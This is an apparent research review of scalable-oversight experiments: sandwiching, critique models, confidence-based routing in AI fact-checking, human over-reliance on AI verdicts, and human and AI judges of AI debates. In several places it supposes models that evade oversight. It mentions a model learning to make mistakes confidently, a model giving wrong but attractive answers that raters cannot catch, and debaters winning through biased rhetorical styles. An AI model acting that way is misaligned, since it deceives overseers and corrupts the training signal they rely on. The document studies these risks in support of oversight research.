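Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first sandwiching experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Some participants answered 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test drawn largely from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. Others answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story. Both groups could chat with an AI assistant in any way they liked. With its help they scored about 10 points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. But only five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one of them from each task's results. The excluded person scored 84% unaided on MMLU, while the others averaged 57%. On the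 stories, the excluded person scored 89% and the others averaged 49%. The exclusions fit sandwiching, which needs people who know less than the model, but they also lowered the unaided averages from about 62% on MMLU and 57% on the stories. The researchers marked the answers with a ready-made answer key instead of using experts.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticize summaries. Labelers read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, then listed the summary's flaws. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When people had written summaries to be deliberately misleading, labelers with help found the planted flaw 50% more often. The model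 supplied about as many flaws as unaided labelers found, so assisted labelers found only about half as many on their own. They may have looked less hard, or the model may already have listed the obvious ones. The model had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, so someone still had to decide whether each objection was sound. Larger models criticized their own summaries better, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to name a flaw was catching up with their ability to detect that an answer had one.

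Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. When the code contained mistakes a language model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", although most of those tasks weren't about code. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. As Jain and colleagues point out, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than the AI alone.

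### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study is much larger, and it did produce a team that beat the AI. In the first wave, 475 recruits from Prolific rated the 1,918 sentences without help. Individuals matched the golden label 75.1% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI. Majority votes of five or six recruits did better, but still worse than the AI. (Jain and colleagues give two figures for these votes, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix.)

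The team gained by dividing the sentences. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the recruits' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. People also found these sentences harder than the rest, but their accuracy dropped less than the AI's. Using the recruits' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on all the others gives

$$0.877 + \frac{280}{1918}\,(0.713 - 0.605) = 0.893$$

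or 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. They didn't depend on that exact value, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

This method's accuracy is limited because no person checked the 1,638 sentences where the AI's confidence was above the threshold. Those sentences contained about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, so even flawless raters on the other 280 sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. An AI in training might learn to make its mistakes with high confidence, if training rewards that.

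### What the assistant should show

For the second wave, Jain and colleagues split their recruits into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and eight saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The parts were its search results, the quotations it had selected from web pages, its reasoning about each claim, its verdicts and its confidence. The tenth group saw two full write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for five of the groups. Jain and colleagues don't state the 45% in the table, but it follows from their other figures.

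| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | | |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | | |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

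Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw only its verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drop was larger, and significant, when raters also saw the AI's reasoning or confidence. Raters may skip checking a conclusion that comes with reasons because checking takes effort and it looks as if someone has already done the work. They did worse even though the tutorial told them that the assistant made mistakes and the screen repeated several times that its output could be misleading.

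Raters who are shown quotations still have to judge the sentence themselves. The software guaranteed that each quotation came word for word from a web page, so a rater could use a good one even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. That may be why accuracy didn't fall on the sentences the AI got wrong. But Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, and didn't check whether the quotations were misleading. A fact-checker that selected only one-sided quotations could probably mislead raters without showing them a verdict, and the study didn't test one.

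The opposing write-ups didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't help raters either, even on sentences where the AI was right. Raters had to read at least twice as much text as with any other kind of help, and some may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

Jain and colleagues found that raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much when they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Unaided raters scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters did better with the bonus, scoring 67.1% against 61.4%.

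### Practice makes the help redundant

Recruits who saw search results and quotations produced the study's best result. Jain and colleagues repeated that condition with 264 people to collect enough ratings for majority votes, which were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy. However, anyone from the earlier rounds could take part, so some of these raters had practised, while the unaided votes used for the 89.3% figure came from the first wave. Jain and colleagues accept that practice may explain part of the difference.

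Results from a third wave suggest that it explains a lot. Individual unaided recruits scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that raters with quotations had scored in the 91.3% experiment. When Jain and colleagues ran the conditions side by side with practised raters, quotations made almost no difference.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
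|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided recruits on doubtful sentences (first wave) | 89.3% |
| AI, with recruits who saw quotations, some of them practised | 91.3% |
| AI, with practised recruits, unaided (third wave) | 90.3% |
| AI, with practised recruits who saw quotations (third wave) | 90.5% |
| AI, with practised recruits who saw the full output (third wave) | 88.9% |

The full output, including the AI's confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters lose more than beginners by following a mediocre adviser because their own judgement is better. The quotations probably stopped helping for a similar reason, since raters who had learned where to look could find good sources themselves. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to keep changing as raters improve, and suggest building assistants that teach.

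Practice may not be the only reason for the improvement, since the pool had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks and weaker raters may have dropped out between waves. Whatever the reason, an employer who had tested the quotations only with beginners would have kept paying for help that no longer made a difference.

### What labels from better raters can show

Accuracy here means agreement with the golden labels. The recruits may make some of the same mistakes as the trained raters who supplied those labels, since both are people working from web sources. That would overstate the recruits' accuracy relative to the AI's. Sending the 280 doubtful sentences to people gained about 30 correct verdicts, but this advantage would disappear if the trained raters and the recruits were both wrong, and the AI right, on 15 of those sentences. Fifteen sentences are 5% of the doubtful ones and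 less than 1% of the whole set, few enough that Jain and colleagues' partial review of the labels could have missed them.

The labels also provided information that no rater or AI in the study could have provided alone. Jain and colleagues used them to choose the threshold, to learn that quotations worked better than verdicts, and to notice when the full output began to do harm. A developer who applied the same method to questions that experts can't answer would have none of this information and would have to assume that what worked on checkable questions carries over.

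### Deference that looks like oversight

Over-reliance is hard to notice when the AI is usually right. If the effects in Jain and colleagues' second wave also held on easier sentences, where the AI is right 90% of the time, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts would score about 82%, and raters who saw only search results and quotations about 78%. An employer comparing these scores would choose to show the verdicts, even though the AI alone would do better than either group and the raters who saw its verdicts would be worse at catching its mistakes.

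Recchia and colleagues suspected that something similar explained Bowman and colleagues' gains. They obtained the transcripts of the original conversations and of a replication with a stronger model. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. Those who sent none did best. In the replication the gap was wider, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. If close questioning had exposed the assistant's errors, one might expect longer conversations to do better. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

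The transcripts don't prove this, because hard questions lead both to longer conversations and to more wrong answers. The rule also can't explain the results on the short stories. Nobody could know those answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and success for these stories, yet participants beat the model. They may have combined what the model told them with their own reading of part of the story.

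On questions of fact, though, the rule alone produces large gains. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60. Without help, this person gets about 55 right. The table shows the person's results when following the rule with three models of increasing strength. The figures are invented, and they assume that as models improve, they first learn what ordinary people know.

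| Model alone | Model's mistakes on questions the person knows | Person and model together | Gain over the person alone | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 16 | 76 right | 21 | 16 |
| 80 right | 3 | 83 right | 28 | 3 |
| 95 right | 0 | 95 right | 40 | 0 |

With the weakest model, the person catches 16 of its 40 mistakes. The strongest model makes five mistakes, all on questions the person can't answer, and the person approves all five. The team's score still rises from 76 to 95, and its gain over the unaided person almost doubles. Anyone who measured only the score and the gain would conclude that oversight was getting better.

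Deference to the model matters even more if the team's verdicts go into training. If the strongest model started giving wrong but attractive answers to questions beyond the person's knowledge, the ratings wouldn't change. Deference works as a way to get answers because the person adds nothing on the questions where they need the model, and it fails as oversight for the same reason.

### People who trusted the AI more after checking it

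Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that participants could rarely answer from memory, to remove the rule's advantage. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. A model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They could not look anything up, but the instructions taught them interrogation techniques that Bowman and colleagues had thought useful, such as clearing the conversation and rephrasing the question. Half of the participants also saw arguments from the model for both answers. Recchia and colleagues describe the experiment in full in an extended version of their paper.

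The chats raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. Participants scored 73% if they had seen the opposing arguments and 69% if they hadn't. People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong: someone who began at 50% would on average have ended up 69% sure of a wrong answer from the model and 82% sure of a right one. The opposing arguments made people more cautious in general, and participants who saw them did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on those questions, so it needs repeating.

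GPT-3.5 was wrong on one question for each participant, and in 72 of these 192 cases the participant still reached the right answer. In 20 of the 72, it had given the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model that is consistently wrong, or skilled at deception, wouldn't reveal its errors in these ways.

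In the second experiment, participants had far more time and could check the answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they moved a slider to show which answer they favoured and how strongly. They then read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, moved the slider again, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools, and moved it a last time. Half also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

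The research questions did not help. Participants who had them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without any research would have scored 75%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with research questions scored 72% and the others 74%. Legal, medical and language experts later judged that only 39% of the research questions on GPT-4's wrong answers would have pointed a beginner in a useful direction. Among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, 55% would have.

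Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and again after doing their own research. This happened even on the 12 questions where the answer was wrong, though confidence rose less. Recchia and colleagues added a $15 bonus for each correct answer in the second wave, but it didn't change this.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a check finds no error. Suppose a wrong answer rests on five claims, one of them false, and a rater who is 75% sure of the answer checks two of the claims at random. The rater has a 60% chance of finding both true and should then become about 83% sure. The rater also has a 40% chance of finding the false claim, and confidence should then drop to zero. Averaged over many wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to 50%. Even if the participants' searches found errors less often than this, a rater who weighs evidence correctly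 should on average lose confidence in wrong answers, or at worst stay equally confident. The participants' confidence rose, which suggests that they misread what they found.

Their notes on each question help to explain how. When they found nothing that contradicted the model, they took this as evidence for its answer, even on subjects where they would have struggled to recognise a contradiction. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others checked whether each statement in GPT-4's reasoning matched their sources. An answer with a wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements, and each one they confirmed seems to have made them more confident in the conclusion too.

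Ten more people answered the same questions using web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as people who had both the model and the web, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign them at random. But the pattern is consistent with the AI's answer pulling everyone towards its own accuracy, which helps poor researchers and holds back good ones. Recchia and colleagues also tried to pass on the skill of the two best researchers by training GPT-4o on 72 records of their searches, but found no way of using the trained model that did better than asking GPT-4o directly.

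Jain and colleagues' raters saw quotations without a verdict, and they did not become worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues' participants saw the verdict before they looked for evidence. Together, the studies suggest that raters should see evidence before they learn the AI's conclusion. Asking people for an opinion first wasn't enough in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because most participants had little idea of the answer and so no opinion to defend. The AI's conclusion may also be hard to hide in practice. Raters who check a chatbot's answers always know what it claimed, and people who assess whether a powerful system is safe can usually guess what it would say about itself.

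Recchia and colleagues state that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The models are also old. A newer model would be right more often on these questions, but raters would be more tempted to defer to it, and its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to find.

### When people and AI do better together

Research on people making decisions with AI is much older than scalable oversight. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to Recchia and colleagues, the loss came from decision-making tasks, and tasks where people create content showed a gain. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed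 no overall effect in either direction, so the general loss may not apply to newer systems.

People and the AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI.

Rating is a decision, so this pattern is some reason to doubt that people will improve a stronger AI's verdicts. Most of the experiments here fit it. GPT-3.5 answered the law, medicine and Lojban questions far better than the participants could alone, but participants working with it did worse than the model alone. On Jain and colleagues' full set of sentences, even raters with help did worse than the AI. On the 280 doubtful sentences, however, people did better than the AI, and raters who saw quotations did better than unaided raters. Routing by confidence works because it identifies the cases where the AI is less accurate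 than people.

Jain and colleagues also cite the meta-analysis's finding that people and AI are more likely to complement each other when the AI does part of a task than when it does all of it. For example, an AI fact-checker can find sources and leave the decision to the rater.

Bowman and colleagues' experiment is an exception, since the participants were weaker than the model but the team still did better than the model alone. With four people on each task, the experiment is weak evidence against a pattern from 106 studies, but the result could be real, because a model can be better than people overall and still be wrong about many things they know. Such models were more common in 2022 than they are now, and as in the invented example, the advantage of adding people shrinks as models learn what ordinary people know.

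Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare every method with open consultancy, where a judge who simply defers to the model already scores as well as it does. They knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method with human judges and a leading model had beaten this baseline. Jain and colleagues' combined system passed a similar test. It was right more often than someone who accepted every AI verdict, by 1.6 points with unaided beginners and by up to 3.6 points with help and practice. Trained people could still establish the answers on this task.

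## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Most of the raters in the previous experiments heard from one assistant and moved towards its answer, even when it was wrong. In a debate, a judge who can't find a mistake alone may still recognise it when an opponent points it out. Researchers have tested this idea with human judges since 2022. Judges usually do better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser defend an assigned answer. How much they benefit seems to depend largely on whether they can check the debaters' claims.

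### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first results came from two 2022 papers, in which Parrish and colleagues found that neither single-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer questions from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. Carro and colleagues describe these as short debates without full access to the information.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY questions but got the opposite result. Michael described the setup in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and the debaters had read them but the judge had not. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters. Each debater defended one of two answers and could show the judge certified quotations from the story. For comparison, other judges heard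 from a consultant, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. A judge who guessed would score 50% in either setup.

Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Part of the reason is that a consultant can leave out evidence that an opponent in a debate could quote. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

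In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the student debaters with language models. Human judges again made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence was better calibrated. When the researchers discarded low-confidence verdicts, the remaining ones were more accurate with debate than with consultancy at every cut-off they tried.

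They also ran the test with language models as judges and varied the debaters' skill. The judge got better at finding the truth as the debaters got better at winning, and worse as the consultant became more persuasive. Michael describes this as the kind of result researchers want to see, because it shows whether making the debaters better at winning also makes the judge more accurate. But the AI judge was too easy to fool, since it sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is right half of the time, such a judge cannot score above 60%, even if all its disagreements are correct. That makes consultancy look bad for reasons that have little to do with debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, later repeated the comparison with a judge they had trained to be better calibrated, and the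 advantage of debate remained.

### What a hidden story can show

When the story is hidden from the judge, a debate can supply the information the judge lacks. Suppose the question is why a character sold her house. One debater says she needed the money and quotes a line in which she counts her debts. The other says she wanted to get away from a neighbour and quotes a later line in which she pays off the debts with an inheritance, before the sale. Any literate adult can see that the later line undermines the first explanation. The judge needed only two lines from a 6,000-word story, and the debaters competed to supply them. As with the list of numbers in the theory of debate, the judge has to settle only one small point, and can do so reliably because neither debater can forge a certified quotation.

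Quotations help much less with a capability gap. If two debaters disagree about whether the 14th step of a mathematical proof follows from the 13th, quoting both steps doesn't help a judge who can't follow the mathematics. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that better access to information is only one way future models may be stronger than their supervisors. Michael and colleagues add that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge to understand, which would leave a stalemate. They also expect that debate may work differently on harder questions, and on political or ethical ones.

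Some real oversight resembles judging a debate about a hidden story. A client who has no time to read a contract of several thousand pages could follow any clause that a debater quoted, and a person supervising an AI agent may have too little time to read its whole log. The experiments are good evidence for cases like these, but much weaker evidence about work that the judge could read in full and still not understand.

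### Judges who start with an opinion

Another limit Michael and colleagues note is that their judges began with no strong opinion, since they hadn't read the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 and climate change that reliable sources could settle but that many people disagree about. They grouped judges by whether their beliefs were mainstream or sceptical, and compared debate with consultancy.

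Carro and colleagues used a similar method and also found that debate did better than consultancy. In a second study, AI models replaced the human judges. Some of the models had a persona, a description of a person whose views they were to adopt, and these were more accurate than both the human judges and the models without personas. But a persona that judges better than people do is a poor imitation of them, so developers who replaced human judges with cheaper, more accurate personas would learn little about how a sceptical person would react to the same debate.

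Carro and colleagues wanted questions that have a correct answer but that, unlike those about COVID-19 or climate change, few people know much about, because people will need help with such questions. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror-image molecules, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each subject they wrote a true general statement and a false one, and then ten pairs of narrower statements that fit them. For supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has built aircraft that fly reliably at supersonic speed. In one pair of narrower statements, the true one is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

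Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. Each had to keep to the general statement that matched its side. In the aviation debate, one debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, while the other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges, recruited on Prolific, agreed not to look anything up. They first said which general statement they believed, then chose between the narrow statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. Each person judged only one topic. About 690 people took part, and Carro and colleagues kept 507 responses after removing those from people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

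### How much the debates helped

| What people did | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% |
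| Majority vote of three people who read the same debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same vote, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, and so are the gains from both kinds of voting. Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The consultant persuaded people about equally well whether it was right or wrong. Questioning a consultant also raised people's confidence by 16 points on average, compared with 10 points for reading a debate.

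Yet 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. With 92 people, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the result doesn't rule out that judges who read a debate do no better than chance. The 16-point gain looks large because the judges started below chance by design. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, randomly dropping responses from the larger group where necessary. People with a false general belief tend to pick the matching narrow statement, and in the debate condition only 9 of these 45 people were right at first.

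After the debate, 20 of the 45 (44%) were right, about as many as if the debate had only made them doubt their belief and guess. Guessing can't explain the result for the other 47 people, who had started with the true general belief. The number who were right rose from 29 to 33, whereas guessing would have lowered it to about 23. But only six of them switched to the right answer and two to the wrong one, too few to show that they had learned something from the debate.

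The consultancy group is also an imperfect comparison, since it started 10 points higher and had less room to improve. Final scores were 9 points higher for people who read a debate than for people who questioned a consultant, but the standard error of that difference is between 7 and 8 points, so chance could account for it.

After reading a debate, people who answered a question about a different part of the same subject scored 58.4%, close to the 57.6% of those who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. But the data are also consistent with a difference of 13 points or more in either direction, and the 58.4% score was not significantly better than chance.

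Open consultancy, where a judge can accept the AI system's answer, is a harder test for debate. Carro and colleagues didn't run that condition, but they did ask several AI models the same questions without a debate. Claude Sonnet 4, which is weaker than the debaters, was right 85% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. A person who asked either model and believed its answer would have done far better than the people who read debates. The comparison is a little unfair to debate, because debate is meant to protect judges from a system that may be wrong or dishonest, and these models had no incentive to mislead. Still, the debaters could together answer nearly all of the questions, and most of that knowledge didn't reach the judges.

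The judges had no certified quotations and couldn't search, so when one debater described Concorde's routes and the other denied that such aircraft worked, the judges had to decide whom to believe. Some of the statements were also debatable. For example, the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs counts as true, but someone who rejects it may only have a stricter idea of what an organ is. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources and didn't have experts in each field check them.

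### Voting, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues got the best score in their study, 65.3%, by forming groups of three people who had read the same debate in different parts of the experiment and counting their individual answers as votes. They weighted each vote by the voter's confidence or counted all votes equally. In half of the groups, most members had started with the false general belief.

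The gain from voting was close to what simple probability predicts. Across the three conditions that supplied the voters, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after reading the debate. If three people with that accuracy make independent mistakes, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, and the measured figure was 62.5%. Weighting votes by confidence changed the result in only a few groups, raising the number that were right from 45 to 47 of 72. Voting therefore seems to have helped by averaging out individual mistakes, but it couldn't do much when voters shared a mistake. Among groups whose majority started with the false belief, the weighted vote was right 44% of the time, against 86% for the other groups.

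Discussion didn't reliably make people more accurate. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another condition, one person chatted with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this could easily be due to chance. People did become more confident. In the human groups, average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 after the discussion.

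An employer could still use judges' confidence. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who only read a debate with those who also discussed one, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of 75 or more. At a cut-off of 85, 75% were right, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. A developer who trained a model only on the confident verdicts would get more accurate labels, but would need another way to settle the remaining cases.

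### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates and recorded more than 75,000 verdicts. The models answered first without seeing the debate, then again after reading it.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
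| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, dropped from well above chance to slightly below it. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with a consultant, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. Debate can add few facts for a model that already knows most of them, and a skilled debater on the wrong side can persuade it to give up the right answer.

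To make the models more like the human judges, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. This lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%, but it didn't make them respond as people had. When Claude Sonnet 4 held a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% with a consultant. When Gemini 2.5 Pro held a false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate. Some of this may have nothing to do with persuasion, because Carro and colleagues told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and each model may have balanced the two differently.

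Panels of AI judges mostly failed to improve on single ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority changed their answer far more often than copies in the majority, whether or not they were right. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, 26% of the minority judges who were right abandoned their answer, compared with only 18% of those who were wrong. Mixing models from different companies reversed this, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%. Increasing the size of a panel from three to seven didn't reliably help. This fits the theory that a jury needs members with different blind spots more than it needs additional members, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement.

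### Style without substance

A debater can also win a judge over through the way it presents its case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four styles that exploit known weaknesses in human judgement: repeatedly returning to the facts stated first (anchoring), building the case on a logical fallacy, using legal and technical jargon, and writing more.

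The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had suspected most. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. The culprit wore pointed heels that leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect was a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. Both debaters had the story, but the judges saw only the debate. For each story, Liu and colleagues generated a plain debate and 16 versions in which a model rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of the four styles and left the other side unchanged, for a total of 68 debates. The correct and incorrect sides were rewritten equally often, so the experiment could separate persuasion from correctness.

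Of 400 people from Prolific who each judged one debate, 369 remained after the researchers removed those who had read too fast or couldn't say what the story was about. When the first speaker used one of the styles, 66.9% of the judges sided with the first speaker. When the second speaker used one, only 49.7% did. Half of the difference is the average shift towards whichever side used the style:

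$$\frac{66.9 - 49.7}{2} = 8.6 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14 points. The estimated effects of the styles were all in the same direction, from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged each style.

Of the 72 people who judged the plain debates, 70.8% sided with the first speaker, 4 points more than when the first speaker used a style. Taken at face value, this means the styles helped only the second speaker. With so few judges the difference may be noise, but the single figure of 8.6 rests on the assumption that the styles work equally well for both speakers.

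Liu and colleagues also had six language models judge each rewritten debate. They kept a debate only if the style had moved at least one model's verdict towards the side that used it and none away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from selected examples, and ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. But training would also select whatever works, so the filter makes the test more relevant to debaters who learn to exploit their judges. A debater rewarded for winning against human judges might find stronger styles than these four.

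An effect of this size matters most when judges are already unsure. If an honest debater normally wins 85% of its debates, a loss of 8.6 points still leaves a strong training signal in favour of honesty. If it normally wins 58%, as in the study by Carro and colleagues, the same loss means it wins slightly less than half. The effects of the styles might cancel out if both debaters used them, but Liu and colleagues gave them to only one side at a time.

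People were bad at spotting the styles. About 55% of those who read a rewritten debate reported noticing some bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% could identify the side that had used the style. They agreed with that side less often than the other readers did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. This would be expected if they marked down that side regardless of its evidence, since it was right half of the time.

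Overall, the judges found the culprit only about 51% of the time, in the plain debates as well as the others, so the debates gave them almost no help even without manipulation. Accuracy was 63% when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a large advantage for the first speaker. But they kept the speaking order the same in all versions of a story, and the real culprit's accuser spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, which may have been easier. With four stories, the data can't separate the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

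People who based their verdict on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Nearly all of the gap came from the necklace story, where the figures were 85% and 25%. In the missing-quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence did worse than the others. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help in some cases, but they would need to know which cases those were.

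### Why the results disagree

Differences between the tasks explain much of the variation in these results. Debate helped most clearly when the debaters could quote from a text the judges didn't have, and the judges could understand the quotations. On the science questions, where nobody could verify a claim, the human gains were modest. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. That would explain why their AI judges, which already had most of the facts, gained so little. It may also help explain why opposing write-ups didn't improve fact-checking in Jain and colleagues' study, where the raters could search the web.

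The detective stories fit this account less neatly, because the judges there couldn't read the text either. But mystery writers hide the solution on purpose, and people who read the whole story often suspect the wrong person. The judges had to reason from the clues as well as learn them, so this was partly a capability gap. After reading the debate, they were roughly in the position of someone who has finished the story but hasn't worked out the solution.

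How well debate appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. Michael et al. and Khan et al. compared it with a consultant who had to defend a wrong answer half of the time, which is an easy baseline to beat when judges are credulous. Carro et al. got their main result by comparing judges' answers with the same judges' earlier answers, which were unusually poor because of how the researchers chose the sample. On the science questions, judges who trusted a good model would have done much better than the debate judges did.

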